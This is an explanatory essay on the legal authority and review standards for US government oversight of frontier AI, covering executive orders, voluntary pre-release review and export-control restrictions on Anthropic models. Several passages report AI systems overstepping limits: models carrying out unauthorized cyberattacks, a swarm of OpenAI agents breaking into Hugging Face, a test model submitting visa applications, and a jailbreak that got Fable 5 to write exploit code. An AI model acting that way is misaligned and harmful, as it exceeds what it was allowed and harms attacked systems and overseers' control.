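# Legal authority and review standards for government oversight of frontier AI deployments

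## What government reviews of AI do and where the power for them comes from

In a government review of AI, public officials examine what an AI model can do and what harm it might cause. The models reviewed are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Reviewers give the model test tasks, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. They may also question the developer about the model's design, its training data and the results of the developer's own attempts to misuse it. Their findings can inform decisions about deployment, which means making a model available to the public, to selected partners or to the developer's own staff.

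Most government reviews of AI in the United States have been voluntary, and developers could have refused them. In June 2026, however, the federal government used export control law to force two models from the developer Anthropic offline for 18 days. What officials may do without a developer's consent is now a practical question, and it depends on whether Congress or the Constitution has given them the power.

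### Three kinds of review and two tests

A pre-release review takes place before the developer offers the model to users. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed in June 2026, provides for a voluntary version. A developer may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Officials can then find a danger before outsiders can exploit it, but this is also when they know least about how people will use the model.

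A recurring review repeats the examination after release, at fixed intervals or when the developer changes the model. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models "prior to and following their public release", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

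An incident can also prompt officials to review a released model again. Unlike recurring reviews, these start from a known harm or near miss. Officials look for the cause and have to decide quickly whether the model can stay in use while they investigate. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes real incidents in which frontier models carried out unauthorized cyberattacks.

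The effects of a restriction depend on when it is imposed. If a release is delayed, the developer loses revenue and perhaps its lead over a rival. Withdrawing a model after release also cuts off customers who have built products on it. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, a withdrawal order may have no effect on copies that others hold.

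Every kind of review needs two tests. An entry threshold determines which models officials review. A restriction standard is the finding they must make before they may delay, limit or stop a deployment. A "significant threat" test, for instance, lets officials restrict a deployment only if it poses a threat above a stated level of seriousness.

The threshold for entering review is easily confused with the standard for restricting a release. For example, officials might set the entry threshold at solving half of a fixed set of hacking tasks, and a new model might solve 60 per cent. The model would enter review, but its score would not establish whether releasing it would endanger anyone. The developer's safeguards may block most hostile requests, defenders may gain more from the model than attackers do, or a rival's product may already offer the same skill to anyone who pays. A restriction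 standard has to account for all of these possibilities.

Mistakes under the two tests also differ in severity. A needless review takes some weeks of testing and exposes some confidential material, while a needless restriction keeps a lawful product off the market. A legislature therefore has reason to set the entry threshold fairly low and the restriction standard high. Recurring and incident reviews need their own versions of both tests, which should settle how large a change or how serious an accident reopens the examination, and whether a short suspension can rest on weaker evidence than a permanent ban.

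Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", with the help of a classified benchmark of cyber skills. The order sets no standard for when officials may stop a release, because it gives them no power to stop one.

### Statutes, agencies, regulations and executive orders

A statute is a law that Congress passes and the President signs, or that Congress passes again over his veto. An agency is an office that carries out statutes. It has the powers Congress has given it, called statutory authority, and no general mandate to prevent harm. A regulation is a rule an agency issues under that authority, and it binds private companies much as a statute does. The agency must normally publish a proposal, consider public comments and explain its choice, and a court can strike down the regulation.

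An executive order is a written direction from the President to the agencies. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, notes that the Constitution does not address such orders and that no statute gives the President a general power to issue them. Lawyers nonetheless accept the practice as an inherent part of the office. According to an older Congressional Research Service report with the same main title, *Executive Orders*, orders have the force of law if they rest on appropriate authority. Agency heads must follow an order because they work for the President, but a company must follow one only where the Constitution or a statute lets the President command companies.

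Presidents can issue and revoke executive orders quickly. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI safety, on 30 October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025. Congress can pass a law to override an order that rests on power it delegated, as the National Constitution Center's *Defining the President’s Constitutional Powers to Issue Executive Orders* explains, but it cannot directly revoke one that rests on powers the Constitution gives to the President alone. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* cites President Truman's desegregation of the military in 1948 as an action with that kind of constitutional support, since the President is commander in chief. Congress can still try to withhold funding for such actions.

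### The steel seizure case

The leading case on the reach of an executive order is the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, from 1952. When a steelworkers' strike threatened production during the Korean War, President Truman issued Executive Order 10340, which directed Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take over the steel mills and keep them running. The mill owners sued, and a district court barred Sawyer from carrying out the order. The Supreme Court upheld the injunction by six votes to three. According to the National Constitution Center's summary of the case, the Court held that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given the President authority to seize the mills. An AI developer challenging an executive order would probably also sue the official responsible for carrying it out.

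Justice Hugo Black wrote the Supreme Court's opinion in *Youngstown v. Sawyer* (1952), but later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence, which sorted presidential action into three categories. Jackson wrote that the President's authority is greatest when Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the President has only his own constitutional powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" where the division of authority may be uncertain. When the President acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, his power is "at its lowest ebb" because he has only his own constitutional powers minus any powers Congress has over the matter.

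Suppose a President ordered every developer to hold back new frontier models for 30 days. The order would be strongest if a statute authorized such holds, because a developer would then have to challenge the statute itself or the President's reading of it. If Congress had not addressed the question, the government would have to rely on the President's constitutional powers, presumably to command the armed forces or conduct foreign affairs. That looks difficult for a commercial product launch at home, given that the Supreme Court did not let the President seize steel mills even in wartime. If a statute forbade licensing of AI models, the order would almost certainly fail.

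It is debatable which of Jackson's categories fits the United States at the end of 2026. If export control law covers the release of a model, an order to hold one back may belong in his strongest category. If no existing statute reaches that far, the order falls into the twilight zone. Members of Congress have proposed mandatory testing before deployment, in H.R. 6356 for example, and the fact that Congress has not enacted it gives an opponent only a weak argument that Congress has refused the power. Black had much better evidence of what Congress wanted, because Congress had voted down a seizure power in 1947 while writing the Taft-Hartley Act on labor disputes.

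*Youngstown* divides power between the President and Congress but does not settle what Congress itself may do to a company's speech or property. A compulsory review therefore requires a statute, but a statute may not be enough.

### Six acts and the authority they need

A review can involve anything from a request to a forced shutdown. The authority needed for each act depends on whether the company can refuse without legal penalty. If it can, the President can usually start the work by order; otherwise, officials need a statute that authorizes the act.

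| Act | Does it need a statute? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for access to a model | No | The developer may decline |
| Publishing findings | No, but statutes limit the contents | Officials are reporting their own work |
| Setting terms for federal purchases | Yes, and procurement statutes already exist | The government is choosing what it buys |
| Demanding documents | Yes | The developer faces a penalty for refusing |
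| Imposing a delay | Yes | Officials forbid an otherwise lawful act |
| Ordering withdrawal | Yes | Officials forbid a lawful act and disrupt existing users |

Executive Order 14409 works by requesting access. Such a request becomes a requirement once officials attach a penalty to refusal, whatever they call it. Congress still has some control over the order through funding. The Congressional Research Service points out that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear how some new tasks will be funded.

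Officials don't need a special statute to announce that a model passed or failed a test, but the federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for them to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authorization. A developer that grants access voluntarily can also ask for confidentiality in return. NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

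An order can put real pressure on companies through federal purchasing. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order that keeps federal agencies from using AI models with what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls "ideological biases or social agendas". A later President could in principle refuse to buy any model that had not gone through a review. Such a condition would apply only to companies that want federal business, and it would have to fit the procurement statutes. Three federal appeals courts blocked enforcement of President Biden's vaccine requirement for federal contractors because they doubted that those statutes authorized it.

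An agency needs a statute to demand a private company's files, just as it does to order a shutdown, because it has no inherent power to compel the company to hand them over. For that reason, President Biden cited the Defense Production Act of 1950 when he required reports from AI developers in Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

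The government needs legal authority to delay a deployment for a day, just as it does for a year, though a court may find the shorter delay easier to justify. Under Section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409, the order's model-review provisions cannot be read to authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws. The administration could therefore run a voluntary program and, in the same month, compel Anthropic to take models down by relying on export control law, though whether that law reaches that far is disputed.

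The same limit applies when the President's target is a state. President Trump's Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), directed federal officials to act against state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the attorney general was to form a task force to challenge those laws, and states with "onerous" ones would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. These instructions concern federal lawyers and federal money. Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, argues that the President has no authority to eliminate the state laws themselves. As of late November 2026, the main federal attempts to override them had not included a statute.

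Voluntary promises are somewhat hard to place in this scheme. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pledge of internal controls, outside audits and board oversight for frontier models. An October 2026 analysis in the National Law Review notes that the accord carries no penalties and creates no new legal obligations. But the law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), warns that a signatory that breaks the pledge could face action for deceptive practices or, if it is a public company, for misleading investors. The statutes behind such actions punish false statements but don't give any official the power to review a model.

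### What Executive Order 14434 changed

On the day of the accord, President Trump also signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. NIST promptly posted a notice that it was updating its communications. A President can do this by order alone because he is telling his own subordinates how to write.

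The order renaming artificial intelligence "super intelligence" did not change the law. For now, it gives the new term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" has in the U.S. Code, at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), which is a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), concludes that the scope of federal law will not change until Congress amends the statutes. The order does not require agencies to change earlier regulations or contracts, and it puts no duty on private parties. On 8 October the President posted that the White House considers people who use the old term to be "THE ENEMY", but neither his post nor the order includes a penalty.

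The order did start a process that could change the law. It required the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to send him proposed legislative language for a federal definition, along with any amendments needed in other statutes, within 60 days, by 28 November 2026. No report of its delivery had surfaced by early December, but Kratsios may still have met the deadline, since the order does not specify whether the proposal will be made public. Sending the proposal to the President does not give it legal force.

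A new definition of AI could affect reviews if Congress adopted it. The current definition covers film recommendation systems as well as frontier models, so it is far too broad to determine which systems should be reviewed. A review law could still use it as a starting point, and a later redefinition would then change which systems the law covers, even if its threat standard stayed the same.

The President has also wanted the new term used outside the agencies, where an order is not enough and a regulation is needed. *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, covers his announcement that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates public companies, would soon make the term mandatory. The commission could issue staff guidance or question companies about their filings, but to bind them it would probably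 need a formal rulemaking with an analysis of costs and benefits. It could then face a lawsuit claiming that the government was violating the First Amendment by compelling speech.

### Timeline, October 2023 to December 2026

- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which requires reports from some AI developers.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110.
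- 11 December 2025: President Trump signs Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which provides for voluntary pre-release review.
- June 2026: The federal government compels Anthropic to suspend access to frontier models under export control law.
- 29 September 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14434 and, with six company leaders, the White House accord.
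- 3 November 2026: Democrats win majorities in both houses of Congress for the term that begins in January 2027.
- 4 December 2026: AP reports that the accord remains voluntary while advocates, experts and industry leaders press Congress to act.

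## The view that voluntary review under an executive order is enough

For most of 2026, the Trump administration asked developers to let it review their frontier models. On the day of the White House accord, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

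The legal argument for this view is that officials need no statute to test a model that its developer provides voluntarily, and that there is no compulsory order for a court to block. Agencies can start with the staff and money they already have.

The main practical argument for voluntary review is speed. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, and officials finished the framework for reviews by 1 August. Congress rarely passes a technology law in four months. Agencies can also revise a voluntary framework as models improve. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis,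 notes that officials must both develop and maintain the order's cyber benchmark, presumably so that it keeps up with new models.

Supporters of voluntary review also want to avoid licensing. Under licensing, a developer cannot release a model until an official approves it, so an understaffed or merely cautious agency can keep a product off the market without finding anything wrong with it. Under voluntary review, a slow agency loses its chance to examine the model and the launch goes ahead.

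This view assumes that developers will cooperate, and they have reasons to. They don't want customers to use their products to attack a hospital, and the government knows things about foreign hackers that they don't. Anthropic first released Mythos to roughly 50 organizations and expanded access to 200 on the day President Trump signed the order, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. This is probably the best evidence for the view, because a developer restricted access to a dangerous model before the order's review process existed. But Anthropic chose those limits itself, so the release shows little about what happens when a developer and the government disagree.

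### The clauses of Executive Order 14409

Section 2 of the order describes the defensive work that early access is meant to support. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) must set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. Companies take part voluntarily. CISA must also help operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". A bank that gets such a model before criminals do can fix its weaknesses before they use the model to attack it.

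Section 3 assigns the review program to the Treasury, the Department of War through the NSA, and Homeland Security through CISA. They must consult the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the President's science adviser and the Secretary of Commerce (through the director of NIST). Section 3(a) directs the three departments to build the classified benchmark for covered frontier models.

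Under section 3(b), developers "would be able to" ask officials whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model, grant the 30 days of access, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners.

The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, which may come well before the public launch. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to fifty security companies on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April. Under the order, government access could begin on 30 January. The order does not specify whether officials keep their access during March, when the security companies have the model too. It also sets no minimum period of access, so a developer that allowed two days of testing would still count as having taken part.

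Access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These protect the developer, whose most valuable asset would be in government hands. The requirement on use could become important because a developer might want a promise that reviewers will not pass their findings to an agency with the power to restrict it.

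The government and the developer choose trusted partners together, but the order gives no criteria for choosing them, as Mondaq points out. Legally, the developer makes the final decision, because nothing in the order forbids it from releasing a model to a company that officials dislike. Still, the clause lets the government influence which companies get a new model early, and early access to a powerful hacking tool is very valuable to a security company.

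The bar on mandatory licensing in section 3(c) also covers permitting, and it applies to the development, publication, release and distribution of new models. But it only governs how to read section 3, so it does not prohibit a licence that rests on some other law. A President could also delete it with a new order.

Section 5 limits the order's legal effect. Because section 5(a) preserves agencies' existing authority, a developer that volunteers for review gets no immunity from other laws. Section 5(b) makes the work subject to applicable law and available funds. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States or its officials. If reviewers kept a model for 45 days, or leaked a finding to a rival, the developer could not sue on the basis of the order and would need a contract or a statute. A citizen also could not use the order to make officials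 review a model they had ignored.

### From 90 days to 30

An early unsigned draft of the order would have made the reviews mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware. The May draft, which President Trump declined to sign, allowed the government up to 90 days of access. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, finds two notable differences between the May draft and the signed order. The signed order cut the 90 days to 30, after some industry officials had pushed for 14, and added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the three departments must consult.

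David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, called the shorter window "a game changer". Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reports his view that thirty days would let companies run the government's review alongside their other preparations, without delaying any release. Sacks said the lawyers who draft executive orders had told him these were calendar days. He added that the program would apply only to models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not to minor updates.

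His argument depends on when the review starts. Officials reportedly told companies in August to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). By that stage, a developer has already finished much of the work that Sacks expected to run in parallel with the review, so the 30 days could well delay the release. But a finished model is much better for reviewers to test than an early version that lacks many of its safeguards.

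The change from 90 days to 30 also shows a weakness of relying on consent. Developers will not volunteer for a review they find too burdensome, so its length depends partly on what they will accept. Thirty days may be enough to test for hacking skills, but no public evidence shows that the drafters chose the number for that reason. Mondaq describes it as a compromise between national security officials and opponents of regulation.

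### The unpublished framework

Officials had 60 days to design the framework. On 3 August a White House official said it "was complete by the deadline", as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported. The next day the administration briefed companies at the White House and told them it would not publish the framework. The order does not require publication, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes.

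The leading developers had some part in the drafting. Fortune (2026) cites a Politico report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft and submitted edits in late July. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on the day of the briefing that these companies had not yet seen the details. Both accounts could be right if the companies had seen a draft but not the final text.

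Outsiders know about the framework's contents only through people who attended the briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30 days, the government's reviewers would have the model in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's staff. If so, the framework covers internal deployment (the use of an unreleased model inside the company), which many earlier proposals left out.

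The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, although the order itself does not. Officials cannot recall downloaded weights, so a review before release would be more useful for an open model than for a closed one. The exclusion also leaves out the Chinese open models that most worry officials in Washington, as Nolan notes, though a voluntary American program would have struggled to reach them anyway.

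It is unclear which companies have joined. Nolan reports that the companies at the 4 August meeting, which included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the arrangement. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that Microsoft also reviewed it that day. Agreeing to the arrangement is not the same as submitting a model. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that companies have no duty to disclose their participation or the results.

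Secrecy is a problem for a voluntary program because companies can't sensibly consent to terms they haven't seen. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported industry concern that companies outside the briefing would stay out of the reviews for this reason. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that even the invited companies were essentially relying on memory. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public "doesn't work" if only technology companies know its contents.

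There is a reasonable case for hiding the test questions, since a hostile government could learn from them what American reviewers look for. The case for hiding the names of participating companies or the rules on storing a model is much weaker. The White House did not respond when Semafor asked for its reasons.

Outsiders have tried to get the document. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democratic senators wrote to the administration asking for details. On 1 September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records. Its request covered the framework, the participating companies and the program's legal authority, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) names several defendants, including the Bureau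 of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Testing agreements with CAISI

The government was testing models by agreement with developers well before the order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within NIST, does much of this work. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and signed the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and continued the testing. Semafor reported that officials expected the August framework to mirror evaluations already under way.

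These agreements have a firmer legal footing than an executive order alone. NIST's basic statute lets it make cooperative research arrangements, and the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directs it to work on standards and measurement for AI. President Trump did not remove either power when he rescinded Executive Order 14110. But neither statute lets NIST compel a company to provide a model, so CAISI has access only as long as the developer's agreement lasts.

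Supporters of voluntary review see CAISI as an encouraging precedent. Developers kept working with it under two Presidents who disagreed on most other AI policy. CAISI's agreements with developers also cover testing after release, while section 3 of Executive Order 14409 covers only access before release. Yet the order does not name CAISI, and CAISI's only role under it comes through the NIST director, who is one of the officials the departments consult.

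### The accord and its deadlines

Executive Order 14409 lets government reviewers examine a model, whereas the White House accord of 29 September relies on companies to examine themselves. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that the one-page text commits the signatories to "four layers of controls and audits". The leaders also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the companies promised to work to keep their tools from hacking or accessing technical systems "in unintended ways".

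The accord was vague about timing until 3 December, when administration officials met the six signatories. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the dates they agreed on. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for setting up internal controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

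Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor by New Year's Eve, but the quality of the audit is harder to judge. Each company hires its own auditor, and neither the accord nor the December dates come with a common standard that a model must pass. Large companies such as Microsoft and Amazon also did not sign the accord, although Microsoft took part in the August review of the framework.

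### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management. They report to the President and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It can hold meetings and write reports without any, and its leaders keep their own agencies' powers.

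The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), that started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology. Counted from the meeting, the period ends on 12 February 2027. The President's science advisers are to write a report on AI risk that covers cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the accord.

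Michael has been assigned to create a system through which AI companies would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). This would fill a gap. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in September that the August framework has no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that a model causes before its release. Reuters gave no date for the new reporting system in its account of the December meeting.

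The Force has already spoken as though reporting were compulsory. Its first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, and its leaders told companies that "delayed notification" and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated". They did not say what the consequences would be. The Force cannot fine a company for reporting late, although Ferguson's commission could act under its own statute if the company had deceived the public.

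The charter suggests that its drafters see a limit to voluntary reporting. UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*, relaying press accounts of a copy, reports that the Force is to prepare recommendations on changes to legislation and may consider a law requiring AI companies to notify the government of breaches, hacking attacks and jailbreaks. No new laws or rules were discussed at the October meeting, but an administration that was sure voluntary reporting would suffice would have little reason to include the option of a notification law in the charter.

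### When a developer disagrees

The most useful test of voluntary review so far has been GPT-5.6, which OpenAI limited to vetted partners at the government's request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected, but OpenAI complied. Under Executive Order 14409, the company could have refused and released the model to everyone.

Supporters can fairly claim GPT-5.6 as a success. The government wanted a narrower release, and OpenAI agreed to one without a statute, a hearing or a lawsuit, even though its chief executive disagreed. Critics reply that OpenAI may have agreed partly because officials had other powers they could have used against it. The outcome alone doesn't show who is right, because a company would have acted the same way whether it was willing or afraid of those powers.

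The GPT-5.6 case also shows a weakness in the argument against licensing. A well-written licensing statute would require officials to state a finding, give reasons and allow an appeal, none of which is required for a request. Executive Order 14409 did not specify what level of danger justified the limit, what evidence would end it or whom OpenAI could ask for a second opinion. A company that always agrees to such requests could face the restrictions of a licence with fewer protections.

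Relations seem to have been easier over OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, which the company began releasing in September. CBS News reported that Altman called the government's review of that model "productive". Without published results, outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers found a problem or whether OpenAI changed anything in response to the review.

A developer that declines a review faces no penalty under the order and may release the model the same day. It gives up the chance to help the government choose early partners, and probably some classified advice about what its model can do.

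The law is much the same for a developer that accepts a review and then ignores the result. If reviewers found that a model could disable a power grid, the order would give them no power to block its release. Officials could urge the company to wait, or warn the public within the limits of trade secrets law and any nondisclosure agreement. Agencies could decline to buy the model. The developer would take on some legal risk, since people harmed in a later attack could cite the finding as evidence that it had known of the danger. It would also commit a crime if it knowingly made a false statement to a federal agency on a matter material to the agency's work, even if it had volunteered the information.

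None of these consequences would reliably stop a release. Supporters' best answer is that refusals will be rare and that section 5(a) keeps other statutes available for the worst cases. The administration used one of them, export control law, against Anthropic within weeks of signing the order. If officials need a compulsory power when a developer refuses review, the voluntary program is enough only for developers that agree to it.

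## The view that export control law already allows compulsory review

In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used a 2018 export statute to force Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline. Congress had passed no law on frontier AI at the time. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer worldwide the night it received his letter.

People who think officials already have the power they need can point to that evening. Congress has let the executive branch require licenses for sensitive technology, and companies that disobey face criminal penalties. Officials can use this power within a day. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended it before a House committee in July. When a member asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, he replied that developers now knew BIS could restrict a model's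 spread if they skipped the voluntary process (S&P Global, 2026). On this view, voluntary review works because officials can restrict the models of developers who refuse it.

Fable 5 had been offline for two weeks when OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 a limited release on 26 June, so OpenAI hardly needed Kessler's reminder. The timing gives some support to the suspicion that OpenAI agreed partly out of fear.

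### Items, licences and is-informed letters

The State Department licenses weapons exports, the Treasury enforces sanctions, and the Commerce Department controls trade in dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. In *AI Export Controls*, Cremean (2025) traces Commerce's power to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out the act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

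ECRA applies to items, meaning commodities, software and technology. "Technology" means information necessary for developing, producing or using an item, so a blueprint or instructions can count. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List and gives each entry a classification number. An exporter uses this number, along with the destination, buyer and intended use, to determine whether it needs a licence. Unlisted American items can still require a licence if the buyer or use is dangerous enough.

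A company that needs a licence applies to BIS, which reviews the application with the State, Defense and Energy departments. Officials can attach conditions to a licence and later suspend or revoke it. Export law is attractive as a review power because officials who can refuse a licence can insist on testing the model first, even though ECRA contains no program for testing AI.

Exports can also happen inside the United States. If a chip company shows controlled designs to a Canadian engineer in its Oregon office, the law treats this as an export to Canada, known as a deemed export. The rule does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents or "protected individuals", a group that includes refugees, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports*.

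BIS usually announces new controls in a public regulation, but it can also send one company an is-informed letter, a private notice that the company needs a licence for a specified export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before it issued a broader public rule. Lutnick used the same tool against Anthropic but applied it to every foreign customer.

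### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. A person close to the company told Reuters' Karen Freifeld that the government had helped test Fable 5 before the release and had approved it.

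Lutnick's letter arrived three days later. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes its central demand that Anthropic obtain a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". A re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change of user or use within a foreign country. The demand covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and set no end date for the licence requirement.

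Lutnick cited as legal grounds 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), the part of ECRA on interim controls for emerging technology, and 15 C.F.R. 744.22, an EAR rule about foreign military intelligence. He wrote that there was an unacceptable risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern getting the models, but he did not explain what had persuaded him.

*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the letter did not restrict. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

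### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The order followed a report from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its computing suppliers. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the research, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. Kessler would not confirm Jassy's involvement. He told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had evaluated the risks itself.

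David Sacks, the former White House adviser, gave the fullest account of the government's side. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports his claim that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after the company refused.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), however, says officials offered only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which essentially involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight of the other models the company tried,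 including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit.

Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a stake in the result, but it named the models and the tasks, which is more detail than officials have offered in public. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

The comparison with other models only partly answers the government's concern. On 12 June officials knew that someone had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, but they may not have known how much further the method could go. Anthropic reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, but it expected that somebody eventually would. If that possibility were enough to justify withdrawal, however, officials could withdraw almost any advanced model, since no developer can rule it out.

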